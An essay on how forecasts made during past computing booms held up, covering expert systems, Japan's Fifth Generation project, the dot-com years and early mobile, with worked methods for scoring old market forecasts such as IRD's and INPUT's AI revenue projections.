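# How Well Forecasts Made During Past Computing Booms Held Up

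## The four booms and the claims made for them

A computing boom is a period of a few years in which money, staff and press attention rush into one computing technology. Booms produce many forecasts. Researchers predict what the machines will be able to do, company heads predict sales, and both often give dates. Most of those dates have now passed, so we can check how often the forecasts were right.

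The evidence comes from four booms: expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, both in the 1980s; the dot-com years of the late 1990s; and early mobile, from the first cellular networks to about 2007.

### Four booms

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program reached a wrong conclusion. The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn a customer's order into a complete, workable list of parts. A typical rule would add a controller if the order had a disk drive but no controller for it. XCON began with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM's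 *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Private investors paid for a rush of startups, large companies set up AI groups, and from 1983 the US military's research agency, DARPA, added public money. The most prominent advocate was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three companies. The boom ended in the late 1980s, when customers found that they had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to automate expertise. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work, and few other firms could afford to do the same. Funding and interest collapsed in what people in the field call the AI winter.

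The Fifth Generation project was a Japanese government plan for a new kind of computer. A programmer would give the machine facts and rules (Hanako is Yuki's mother; a mother's mother is a grandmother) rather than a list of instructions, and it would answer questions by proving the answers from them, using many processors at once. ICOT, the Tokyo institute that ran the project from 1982, called this "logical inference using knowledgebases" in its *Aim of the Project*. The trade ministry, MITI, sponsored the work, and eight electronics firms lent young engineers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, spoke for the project in Japan. Its most effective publicists abroad were Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, two Americans who wanted their own country to respond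 to it. Their book *The fifth generation* (1984) presented the project as a challenge to American leadership in computing. The project ended in 1992. It had produced five models of parallel machine, one of them with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, but none was a commercial success.

A dot-com was a company that planned to make its money through a website, by selling toys, groceries or advertising, for example, and that usually put growth ahead of profit. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, say the boom sped up on 9 August 1995, when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. The Nasdaq, the share index with the most American technology companies, closed that day at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and was back at 1,185 by 23 September 2002. Venture capitalists invested first and the public followed, and many in both groups were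 inexperienced. Venture investors with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000. Founders and stock analysts made many of the claims for the boom, as did *Wired* magazine, whose features editor, Peter Leyden, wrote a 1997 cover story called "The Long Boom" with the futurist Peter Schwartz. On its cover, the magazine promised the whole world 25 years of "prosperity, freedom and a better environment". Dunn (2022) revisited that promise in *The end of the Long Boom* when the 25 years were up.

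A cellular network divides a territory into small cells, each with its own low-power radio mast. The signals fade over a short distance, so masts a few cells apart can use the same frequencies for different calls, and the network passes a call from mast to mast as the caller moves. Older car-telephone systems had one powerful transmitter for a whole city and could carry only a few calls at once. Commercial cellular service began in Tokyo in 1979, in the Nordic countries in 1981 and in Chicago in 1983. Telephone companies and their investors paid for the networks. The excitement peaked in 2000, when operators bid about £22.5 billion in Britain and about €50 billion in Germany for licences to run "third-generation" networks, which operators and handset makers such as Nokia promoted as a way to put the internet on the phone. Telecom shares then crashed along with the dot-coms, but people kept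 buying phones, so the boom has no clear end date. A convenient end point is 2007, when Apple's iPhone went on sale.

### What a boom narrative contains

Most people learned about these technologies through a boom narrative rather than a list of forecasts. A boom narrative is the widely repeated story of what a technology will do and why it defines an era. It combines several separate claims, which listeners tend to accept or reject together. The claims are of five kinds, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck's article has an example of each.

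- Capability: what the technology will be able to do. Fifth Generation computers would converse in ordinary language and understand speech and pictures.
- Adoption and market size: how many people or firms will use it, and what they will spend. Intelligent machines would go from hand-built curiosities to a mass-market product, as cars had.
- Timing: when any of this will happen. Japan would have its advantage "perhaps by the middle of the next decade", which means about 1995.
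- Winners and returns: who will lead, and who will make money. Even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business.
- Wider effects: what will change in the economy and society. The machines would raise productivity in farming, fishing and services, and help Japan with the problems of an ageing population.

Many claims combine two kinds of forecast. Leyden and Schwartz predicted that a fifth of Americans would be shopping remotely for groceries around 2005. Their prediction includes both a level of adoption and a date, and either could be wrong even if the other was right.

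The kinds of claim do depend on one another, but mostly in one direction. When a capability claim fails, the claims about adoption and winners usually fail too, because a machine that does not work will not sell for long. But a technology can work and spread and still ruin the people who backed it early. In February 2000 the stock market valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although eToys had sold only $30 million of goods in 1999, about what Toys "R" Us took in a day. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, described online retail as a land grab. Families did come to buy toys online, but eToys shares fell from $86 that February to nine cents before the company shut down in March 2001.

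John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disputed the schedule for the Fifth Generation project in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), but he accepted some of the book's other claims. He had little doubt that ICOT could build parallel machines for logic programming, which was "straightforward engineering", and he agreed that knowledge engineering would grow in importance. But some of the goals, above all common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries, which could not be scheduled for a given year.

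A forecast that bundles many claims together is hard to prove wrong unless each claim is checked separately. Leyden later judged that the broad lines of "The Long Boom" had come true, since internet users had grown from 25 million to 4 billion and Apple, close to bankruptcy in 1997, had become the first trillion-dollar company. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, notes that the same essay described a Russia with a sound market economy, an America with a new "spirit of generosity", and gains for everyone, none of which matches the present. They are largely judging different claims, since Leyden's evidence is mostly about adoption and returns and Karpf's is mostly about wider effects. But Karpf has a good point about method, because it is hard to see what Leyden would have counted as a failure. The 1997 essay listed ten things that could spoil the boom, and Leyden accepts that all ten happened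 in some form, yet he still counts the forecast as a success.

### Who was speaking, and what they had to gain

Company heads had the most direct need for investors to believe the story. eToys was deliberately losing money to build its brand, and Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that it could not raise the cash to survive once investors stopped sharing Lenk's view of the world. A founder in that position cannot easily publish a cautious forecast, whatever they privately think.

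Stock analysts looked more like outsiders, but their employers often earned fees from the companies they rated. In an e-mail quoted by CNN/Money (2002), Merrill Lynch's internet analyst, Henry Blodget, warned that unless management explained how to treat "sensitive banking clients", his team would start rating shares as it saw them, whatever the consequences for the rest of the business, which implies that it had not always done so. In a settlement announced by the SEC (2003), the US stock market regulator, Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the charges. The most serious charge was that he had published research on one company that contradicted negative views held privately. The charges concerned only seven companies, so they do not show how common the practice was, but they do mean that a published forecast may not reflect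 what the forecaster believed.

People can promote a boom without being dishonest, though. Monash, an analyst who followed the AI companies of the 1980s, admits in *Historical notes on artificial intelligence* (2015) to earning banking fees by steering people into money-losing investments in three of them. One was Teknowledge, whose standard demonstration used about 40 rules to pick a wine for dinner. In *AI memories*, Monash recalls suggesting a more serious demonstration, being alarmed to hear that the company lacked the resources for one, and not taking that warning seriously enough. Monash's biggest banking bonus came from helping Teknowledge raise money.

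Market research firms, whose figures appear in most press coverage of a boom, sell their reports largely to companies that are in a market or considering entering it. High forecasts are probably easier to sell to these customers than low ones. This inference from how the business works is much weaker evidence than Blodget's e-mails.

Researchers wanted grants and students, and by the 1980s some also owned shares. Feigenbaum used the Japanese project to call for an American programme on the scale of the space shuttle. McCarthy observed that Western computer scientists in general had used it to spur their governments. Governments had their own reasons to listen. Japan wanted to stop depending on imported science and shed its reputation for copying, and its planners wrote openly of gaining "bargaining power". DARPA won money from Congress by promising direct military uses. Britain and the European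 Community also started programmes because they believed leadership in computing would soon matter more than traditional manufacturing. In the mobile boom, governments had a simpler interest, since they could collect more for licences if operators believed in the mobile internet.

Journalists needed stories that people would read. McCarthy thought that publicity for AI ran in a cycle of about seven years, in which every editor wanted an article and then, suddenly, none did. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter at *Science*, gave a kinder account at a 1984 conference panel, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He said that reporters write about what they and their readers care about, such as schools, jobs and privacy, and that AI researchers seldom had anything substantive to tell them on those subjects.

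The sceptics had interests as well. McCarthy's own field was common-sense reasoning, and on a visit to ICOT he asked who was working on it and was told that nobody was. The review also recommends public money for researchers' own unsolicited proposals, which would have suited McCarthy's kind of work. On the 1984 panel, Roger Schank of Yale complained that companies were drawing people away from science, though he had just started another company himself. These roles overlap too much to sort speakers neatly into interested and disinterested, but they do suggest the direction of each speaker's errors. A founder raising money should tend to predict too much, and a scientist who sees the money going to somebody else's approach should perhaps tend to predict too little.

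### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If 10 out of 40 old forecasts of a market's size came within a factor of two of the truth, a new forecast of the same kind starts with a one-in-four chance of doing as well, before anyone looks at its details. The set of past cases, here the 40 old forecasts, is the reference class.

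Calculating a base rate is trivial, but choosing which class of forecasts to use is harder. The 1997 forecast about groceries belongs with forecasts about shopping, forecasts in magazines, forecasts made eight years ahead, and forecasts made while share prices were soaring. These classes may well have different base rates, and there is no rule for choosing among them.

A class of famous booms is also flawed because people remember those booms for what happened in them. Goldfarb and Kirsch give the example of racehorses: if every Triple Crown winner ate a lot of oats, a breeder could learn nothing from this without checking what the losers ate. They therefore studied 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them, and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones, including the internet. Their sample is much better constructed than a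 set of four well-known booms, but they used it to study when speculative bubbles form, not how often forecasts came true.

The four booms also fall into two related pairs. Expert systems and the Fifth Generation shared a decade, a set of ideas and a leading advocate, and American fear of the Japanese project helped pay for American expert systems. Dot-coms and mobile operators raised money in the same markets and crashed together. For a question such as whether the funding lasted, the four booms are therefore closer to two observations than to four. There are far more individual claims, but claims from the same boom tend to fail together, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent claims would.

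Finally, computing a base rate requires a rule for deciding when a forecast has come true. If a fifth of Americans had started buying groceries online in 2015, Leyden and Schwartz's forecast could be counted either as wrong or as right about the groceries but ten years off on the date.

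## How an old forecast is scored

An assessor should decide what would count as success before looking up what happened, because it is easy to adjust the criterion to fit the expected answer once the outcome is known. The assessor then finds the original text, reduces it to a claim with a quantity and a date, finds a measurement of the outcome that uses the same definition, and compares the two figures.

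One example is a forecast from 1983, at the start of the expert systems boom. International Resource Development (IRD), a Connecticut market research firm that was selling a 167-page report on artificial intelligence for $1,650, expected AI revenue to grow from $70 million that year to $8 billion in ten years.

### Finding the original text

In *IRD Report*, Laws (1983) copied a summary of the IRD forecast from the magazine *IEEE Computer* into an online discussion group. This summary is the easiest version of the forecast to find. It gives the headline figures but not the region they cover, and it defines the market only as "all AI hardware, software, and services". The full report might give more detail.

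Second-hand reports of spoken remarks are riskier. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many well-known AI predictions back to their sources. One of the most repeated comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also made errors that anyone can check, such as getting Alan Turing's first name wrong, and he wrote that a robot could travel about the moon for months when it could barely get down a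 straight corridor.

Minsky was not a neutral witness either. He recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest endorsement by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. The safest course is to drop the *Life* quotation and use the forecast Minsky published under his own name in 1967, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also wrong, but it was about the 1990s rather than 1978.

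Quoting a forecast accurately but without its context can still distort it. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, famously wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that this sentence begins with the word "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically". Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. This seems a little generous, because Simon still made the claim about capability, and it had clearly failed by 1980. But the context does show that he didn't expect machines to take everyone's job, although the quotation alone suggests he did.

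Errors of this kind probably make old forecasts look more extreme than they were, because people repeat a startling sentence more readily than a qualified one. Muehlhauser found that some early AI researchers were far too optimistic, but that later writers commonly exaggerate that optimism.

### Turning the text into a claim

IRD's claim is that revenue from AI hardware, software and services will be $8 billion in 1993. The horizon, the time between the date of a forecast and the date it is about, is ten years.

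Each claim in a text gets its own score. One prediction in the 2004 survey behind Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* said that the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks by 2014 and that this would increase trust in society. Many experts accepted the first claim but rejected the second.

How finely to divide a text into separate predictions is partly subjective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model list the predictions in a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Arb Research, a consultancy, had already listed 14. The model listed 15, but they matched only ten of Arb's. Spicer suspects that the model had merged Arb's separate items on a space station and a return to the moon into other predictions about space. An earlier model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run.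 Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still report different hit rates, so the list of predictions should be final before scoring starts.

### Finding the outcome

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome figure that covers the same thing, place and time, and often no such figure exists. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the seemingly simple example of a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The two sources that researchers found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15.

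Comparing a forecast with the wrong outcome can greatly change its score. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, scored predictions about AI that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021. One was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Spicer first compared this with a model trained with about a fourteenth as many, but corrected the entry after a commenter pointed out a larger model from the same year. By that comparison, the prediction was too high by less than a factor of two.

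The best available figure for checking the IRD forecast comes from the US Commerce Department. Its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) put the world market for AI systems in 1993 at about $900 million.

### Calculating the error

The forecast ratio is the forecast figure divided by the actual figure. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high, and a ratio below 1 means it was too low.

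forecast ratio = $8,000 million ÷ $900 million ≈ 8.9

The log error is the base-10 logarithm of the forecast ratio. Averaging log errors is less misleading than averaging the ratios themselves. If one forecast is ten times too high and another ten times too low, their ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average about 5 and make the pair look far too optimistic. Their log errors are +1 and −1, which average zero.

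log error = log₁₀(8.9) ≈ 0.95

A log error of 0.3 means a factor of two, and IRD's 0.95 is almost a factor of ten. Averaging the log errors of many forecasts shows whether they tend to be too high or too low. The size of a typical error is the average taken without the plus and minus signs, so that high and low forecasts don't cancel out.

The implied yearly growth is the steady rate that would turn the starting figure into the final one.

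growth = (final figure ÷ starting figure)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

forecast growth = (8,000 ÷ 70)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 61% a year

actual growth = (900 ÷ 70)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 29% a year

IRD looks less foolish when its forecast is judged by growth rate. It was right to expect fast growth, since 29% a year for a decade is very good for a business. But it expected about twice the true rate, and compounding over ten years made the error much larger. Growth rates also help in comparing forecasts with different horizons. A forecast that is nine times too high after ten years overshoots by about 24% a year, while one that is nine times too high after only two years overshoots by a factor of three each year.

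Muehlhauser complains that old forecasts rarely come with a baseline, meaning a prediction from a simple method that a careful forecaster should beat. The simplest baseline for a market is no change. A 1983 forecast that AI revenue would stay at $70 million would have been about 13 times too low, a log error of −1.11. By that measure, IRD's forecast of $8 billion was slightly more accurate.

This result depends on what counts as the AI market, however. The Commerce Department's $900 million includes systems that companies and the military built for their own use. IRD forecast revenue, which normally means money from customers and so excludes those systems. Sales by AI vendors came to only about a third of the total.

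| What counts as the 1993 market | Actual figure | Forecast ratio | Log error | Yearly growth from $70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, including in-house systems | $900 million | 8.9 | 0.95 | 29% |
| North America, including in-house systems | $600 million | 13 | 1.12 | 24% |
| World, vendor sales only | about $300 million | 27 | 1.43 | 16% |
| North America, vendor sales only | about $200 million | 40 | 1.60 | 11% |

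The growth figures assume that IRD's starting figure of $70 million covered the same things as the outcome in each row, which nobody can verify from the summary. Worldwide vendor sales are probably closest to what IRD meant. By that definition, the forecast was about 27 times too high. Assuming no growth would have been much closer, at about four times too low.

IRD's forecast also included hardware, whereas the Commerce Department defined AI as software. But to bring the forecast within a factor of two of the actual figure, AI hardware sales would have to add $3.1 billion, more than three times everything the department counted. American prices also rose by about 45% over the decade, so if the $8 billion was in 1983 dollars, the ratio of forecast to actual sales rises from 8.9 to about 13.

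A broad enough definition of AI could still make the forecast look accurate. The Commerce Department credited AI research with spreadsheets, e-mail and spell-checkers, among other things, and counting all of those as AI products would bring the total much nearer to $8 billion, perhaps past it. The department found AI "difficult to define as a distinct industry". A scorer can best guard against this problem by using the forecaster's own definition and, where that is ambiguous, publishing the whole range of results. IRD's forecast was much too high on every line of the table, so only the size of its error is uncertain.

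### Claims without a number

Many claims have no figure to divide by. Arb Research gave such claims 2 points if they were unambiguously right, 1 if they were ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if they were unambiguously wrong, and Spicer used the same scale for Kokotajlo's predictions. In words:

- A hit is a claim that came true by its date on every reasonable reading.
- A partial hit is a claim that nearly came true by its date, or that is true on one reasonable reading and false on another.
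- A miss is a claim that was clearly false at its date on every reasonable reading.
- A claim that no outcome could have made false gets no score, and the assessor reports how many of these there were.

A forecast that comes true well after its predicted date is a miss, but the delay is worth recording. If the grocery forecast in *Wired* had come true in 2015, it would be a miss with a ten-year lag. The scorer can choose how late a near miss can be, as long as the limit is the same for every forecast.

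A forecast can be a partial hit when its wording has two possible meanings. According to the summary of IRD's report, Dave Ledecky of IRD did not expect widespread medical use of AI "for about five years". This was wrong if he meant that AI would be common in medicine around 1988, but right if he meant only that it would not be common before then.

Assessors will disagree about cases like this. Spicer's model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten Asimov predictions that both had found. Differences in method can also lead to opposite verdicts on futurists as a group. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) drew a fairly favourable conclusion from Arb's work, while the blogger Dan Luu considers futurists' record quite bad, according to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

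A simple count of hits also gives obvious predictions as much credit as difficult ones. Arb and Spicer therefore rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on, and multiplied that rating by the score for correctness. This helps, but a wrong prediction gets zero whether it was reckless or cautious.

### Why a vague claim can hardly fail

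A forecast is informative to the extent that it rules out possible outcomes. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The forecasters did not say how accurate a weather forecast had to be to count as reliable, so almost any weather service could fulfill the 1964 forecast.

A forecast that includes a number can still be hard to score. In Elon University's archive of early internet predictions, the marketing writer Bill Eager says in 1994 that American revenue from wireless data "could approach $10 billion annually by the year 2000". Eager would have been right if revenue had been $9 billion, but even at $1 billion, Eager could still say that it could have been more. A probability would have been better than "could". A single failure cannot refute a forecast made with 70% confidence, but if only three in ten of someone's 70%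 forecasts come true, that person is overconfident. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters hardly ever gave probabilities.

Leaving out the date has a similar effect. IRD thought that AI software might come to dominate the computer industry, with more and more programming done in Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers, "or other AI-based 'natural' languages". For decades this looked like a miss, since Lisp remained a niche language. But people can now get a program written by describing it to a language model in English, so a generous reader could call the forecast a hit, and the summary gives no date that would rule this out.

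Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, collected 244 predictions about the internet from the press of 1993 to 1995 but decided not to grade them, because the wording of most made them "impossible to measure". For example, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT predicted that internet users would send out software agents to put together a personal electronic newspaper. Some users did, but Negroponte had not said how many would.

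Scoring vague claims as hits would favour the vaguest forecasters. But leaving them out removes most claims about wider effects and keeps most claims about market size, so the hit rate then describes only the more precise claims made during a boom.

### Which forecasts get collected

A base rate needs many forecasts, and the easiest to find are the famous ones. Relying on these causes selection bias, because the forecasts people remember or collect are not typical of those made. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026), for example, called predictions by Bill Gates about mobile devices and online payments "prescient". New Statesman (2016) chose a more amusing one from 1995, in which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, looked forward to his daughter finding a colour screen in her cereal packet. Muehlhauser notes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list successes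 and writers who don't tend to list failures. Neither kind of list can yield a base rate, because the author chose the entries by how they turned out.

The alternative is to collect forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they came true. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, compiled in 2003 with money from Elon and Pew, contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. According to Elon University, the communications professor Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" and eight months searching for those names in books, newspaper databases and search engines. They also included predictions they came across by other people. They found material in nearly 500 publications and left out statements without a clear date.

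The archive is a much better sample than a list of blunders, but it has limits:

- The search started from people who were already prominent, and Gates and Negroponte are somewhat over-represented because both wrote whole books of predictions.
- Many quotations come through reporters and editors, with the same risks as Minsky's in *Life*.
- The researchers looked for cue words that included "could", "may" and "someday" as well as "will", so hedged statements went in alongside firm ones.
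- Elon did not grade the predictions, because it was too soon to judge most of them. The archive has no hit rate of its own, though someone could draw a random sample from it and score that.

The archive also includes some famous blunders. In one entry, the research firm Jupiter Communications forecast $3.1 billion of online consumer sales for 1998. Actual sales were over $13 billion, which gives a forecast ratio below 0.24. Elon's student researcher took this entry from a 1999 magazine article, "The Five Worst Predictions of the Internet Age", not from Jupiter's own report. Anyone using the archive to estimate how often market forecasts failed would have to remove entries like this one.

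Collections of AI forecasts have similar problems. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 published predictions in one collection, all about when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence, came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. The researchers who assembled the collection moved in some of the same circles, and others might have found quite different forecasts.

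One way to avoid hand-picking forecasts is to include every discussion from a given place and time. For *HN Time Capsule*, Karpathy (2025) had a language model grade the discussions of all 930 articles on the daily front pages of Hacker News, a technology forum, for December 2015. Voters chose those articles ten years before the grading, when they could not have known which predictions would come true.

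They and the editors of the 1980s could have favoured exciting predictions, though. *IEEE Computer* ran its summary of the IRD report under a headline about "rapid growth", and it might not have covered a report predicting slow growth.

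## Expert systems: market forecasts and results

IRD's $8 billion forecast was among the most inflated of the expert systems boom. Other forecasters interviewed vendors or counted the people who could do the work, and one published grades for his own predictions. Their forecasts were more accurate than IRD's, but most were still too optimistic.

### The case for expert systems

Edward Feigenbaum argued that intelligence depends more on knowledge than on clever reasoning. A specialist outperforms other people mainly by knowing a great deal about a narrow subject. According to Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional. A company that believed this could hope to copy the expertise of its scarcest employees for the cost of interviewing them and writing a program.

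Some early programs seemed to support his view. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis about the AI companies of the 1980s, describes Mycin, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics about as accurately as physicians did. Under one of its rules, if a patient with meningitis had serious burns, the infection might be bacterial and no organisms were visible in the stained sample, Mycin treated these facts together as evidence for one particular bacterium.

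Mycin was a research project, however, and businesses were more impressed by XCON, which DEC used every day. DEC's programmers had already tried and failed to automate the same job with conventional software. By 1984 XCON was configuring more than 97% of VAX computers sold, and the share of delivered systems with configuration errors had fallen from 35% to 2%. These figures come from Johnson's *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, which summarises a report for the London research firm Ovum. But XCON had also grown from 480 rules to more than 2,000 by early 1984.

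DEC's figure of $40 million a year in savings covered both XCON and a related system. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from about 1987, gave $25 million for XCON alone. Both figures could be right, but any such figure depends on a guess about what DEC would have done without the program. Johnson thought the main benefit was that DEC could keep letting customers choose almost any combination of parts, which would otherwise have become unworkable as sales grew.

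More broadly, Johnson claimed that expert systems promised to be a "major innovation" on a par with disk storage, high-level programming languages and the personal computer, each of which had opened new markets and set off another spurt of growth. His reasons were that expert systems could do jobs nobody had managed to program, that non-programmers could read the rules, and that the accompanying software tools might make programmers several times more productive. He acknowledged that of more than 180 projects in the United States and Britain, perhaps 20 were in routine use, and almost all of those were small.

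Large companies soon announced ambitious plans. Ed Mahler, who ran DuPont's AI programme, told Time that the company had 200 expert systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. IBM had 50, and its head of AI, Herbert Schorr, expected the number to double every year for the next few years. In 1988 Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Penny Nii collected similar success stories in *The Rise of the Expert Company*, which had "huge profits" in its subtitle. After reading it, the Los Angeles Times reviewer had little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked.

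### How large the market became

*Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (INPUT, 1985) is the most useful market forecast to check because it states what it covers. INPUT, a market research firm that wrote for software and computer-services companies, expected customers to spend $115 million on AI in 1985 and $885 million in 1990, growth of 50% a year. These sums included expert systems, the tools for building them, AI programming languages, and natural language systems, which turned typed English into commands such as database queries. They excluded robots, machine vision, simple speech recognition, and specialised hardware sold without added software.

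Nobody seems to have measured exactly this market in 1990. Phillips gives an average of about $400 million for the whole AI industry that year, so INPUT's forecast was about 2.2 times too high. If the $400 million includes computers built specially for AI, which INPUT mostly left out, the error was larger. Phillips warns that reputable magazines published very different numbers for the same year.

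The Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* has figures for separate parts of the market, but only for 1993.

| Part of the market | INPUT's forecast for 1990 | Nearest measured figure | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | $885 million | about $400 million in 1990 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| Expert systems, tools and languages | $685 million | $350 million in 1993 | 2.0 | 0.29 |
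| Natural language systems | $200 million | $64 million in 1993 | 3.1 | 0.49 |

The 1993 comparisons make INPUT's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because they allow the market three more years to grow. The $350 million for expert systems also includes $171 million of work that companies did for themselves. Without that work, the forecast was 3.8 times too high. This may overstate the error, because INPUT expected more than half of all AI spending to go on professional services such as custom programming, and the department may have counted some of that as in-house work. The department's figure for natural language included speech recognition and INPUT's did not, so INPUT's forecast was more than 3.1 times too high on its own definition.

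INPUT estimated 1985 spending on expert systems, tools and languages at $75 million, close to the $74 million in sales that Phillips reports, but it overestimated growth. If the whole market went from $115 million to $400 million, it grew by about 28% a year, a little over half the rate INPUT expected.

Other forecasters did much worse over a shorter horizon. In 1986, according to Phillips, projections for the AI market of 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. These were about 5 and 30 times too high, or log errors of 0.70 and 1.48. Arthur D. Little also sold consulting on expert systems, so a high forecast could have brought it customers. Its forecast is consistent with that incentive but doesn't prove that the firm inflated the figure.

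### How many systems companies built

Johnson based his forecast on how many people could build expert systems rather than on extending a sales curve. He estimated that the United States had about 200 knowledge engineers at the beginning of 1982, 400 in 1983 and 700 in 1984. A major system took about three years to finish, and some projects would fail. He concluded that by 1988 Americans could complete more than 1,000 small commercial systems but barely 200 major ones.

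This forecast was, if anything, too low. Paul Harmon, the editor of a trade newsletter, estimated in early 1990 that there were several thousand small to mid-sized systems and several hundred mid-sized to large ones. His categories do not exactly match Johnson's, and his estimate came more than a year after the date Johnson was forecasting, but Johnson had the right order of magnitude for both groups. He probably did well because he started from a real constraint on the industry. Unlike most forecasters of the period, he also said in advance that he would accept that the hopes had been unrealistic if the big projects in oil, finance and probably defence did not begin to produce results by 1986 and the computer industry did not come to depend more on expert systems.

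DuPont's plan can't be scored because no count from 1990 is available. To grow from 200 systems to 2,000 in about three years, the company would have had to more than double its total every year. It would then have owned a large share of the several thousand systems that Harmon thought existed in the whole country. That seems unlikely, though his count was rough and could have missed small programs on office PCs. Even an exact total would be a poor measure of value, because it would count XCON as one system and also count as one system a 40-rule program that one engineer wrote for a single machine.

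### A forecaster who graded himself

Harmon's newsletter for managers and developers, *Expert Systems Strategies*, cost $347 a year. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), he reviewed his 11 predictions for 1989 and judged eight right, one mostly right and two wrong. He had wrongly expected impressive new tools for the Macintosh and had picked the wrong leader in the market for workstation tools.

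That is a hit rate of 73%, but many of the predictions were easy. One was that researchers would stay interested in neural networks without finding many commercial uses for them. Harmon called the set "pretty general and rather conservative". At least one grade was generous. He had predicted that Lisp machines and general-purpose tools written in Lisp would "all but disappear" in 1989, and he marked this as right even though vendors sold about 970 of the tools that year, up from about 900 the year before. The 1989 count includes two products that he had previously put in other categories, so sales of the same products may have fallen, but the tools had not disappeared.

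His forecasts of unit sales were a harder test.

| Type of tool | Forecast for 1989 | Estimated sales | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 7,000 | 4,500 | 1.56 | 0.19 |
| Mainframe | 400 | 237 | 1.69 | 0.23 |
| Lisp-based | 1,100 | 970 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| For one kind of problem | 200 | more than 200 | below 1 | below 0 |

Sales of small PC tools also fell well short of Harmon's forecast of 70,000. VP-Expert, which accounted for the great majority of sales, seems to have sold about 30,000 copies that year.

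Harmon's errors were smaller than INPUT's, but he was forecasting only one year ahead. He overshot by 56% in a year for mid-sized tools, while INPUT's forecast for the whole market overshot by about 17% a year over five years. Harmon also knew the industry far better than most forecasters. He spoke to vendors and their customers all year, and vendors gave him sales figures in confidence.

His forecast of 7,000 mid-sized tools was too high partly because he overestimated the existing market. He started from an estimate that vendors had sold 4,500 in 1988, but later found that some of those sales were European and cut the figure to 3,500. Applying the same growth rate to the corrected figure would have given a forecast of about 5,400, only about a fifth too high. For mainframe tools, he was much closer on revenue than on units. He expected vendors to earn $25 million, and they earned about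 $22 million because a higher average price partly made up for selling fewer copies than he forecast.

Harmon's income figures are inconsistent in two places. He projected that in 1990 American tool vendors would take in $108.5 million from products and $32.6 million from consulting. These add up to $141.1 million, but the printed total is $131.1 million. Correcting the sum raises his forecast growth for the year from 25% to 35%. He also gives two figures for 1989 income from mid-sized tools, $23.5 million in the table and about $30 million in the text.

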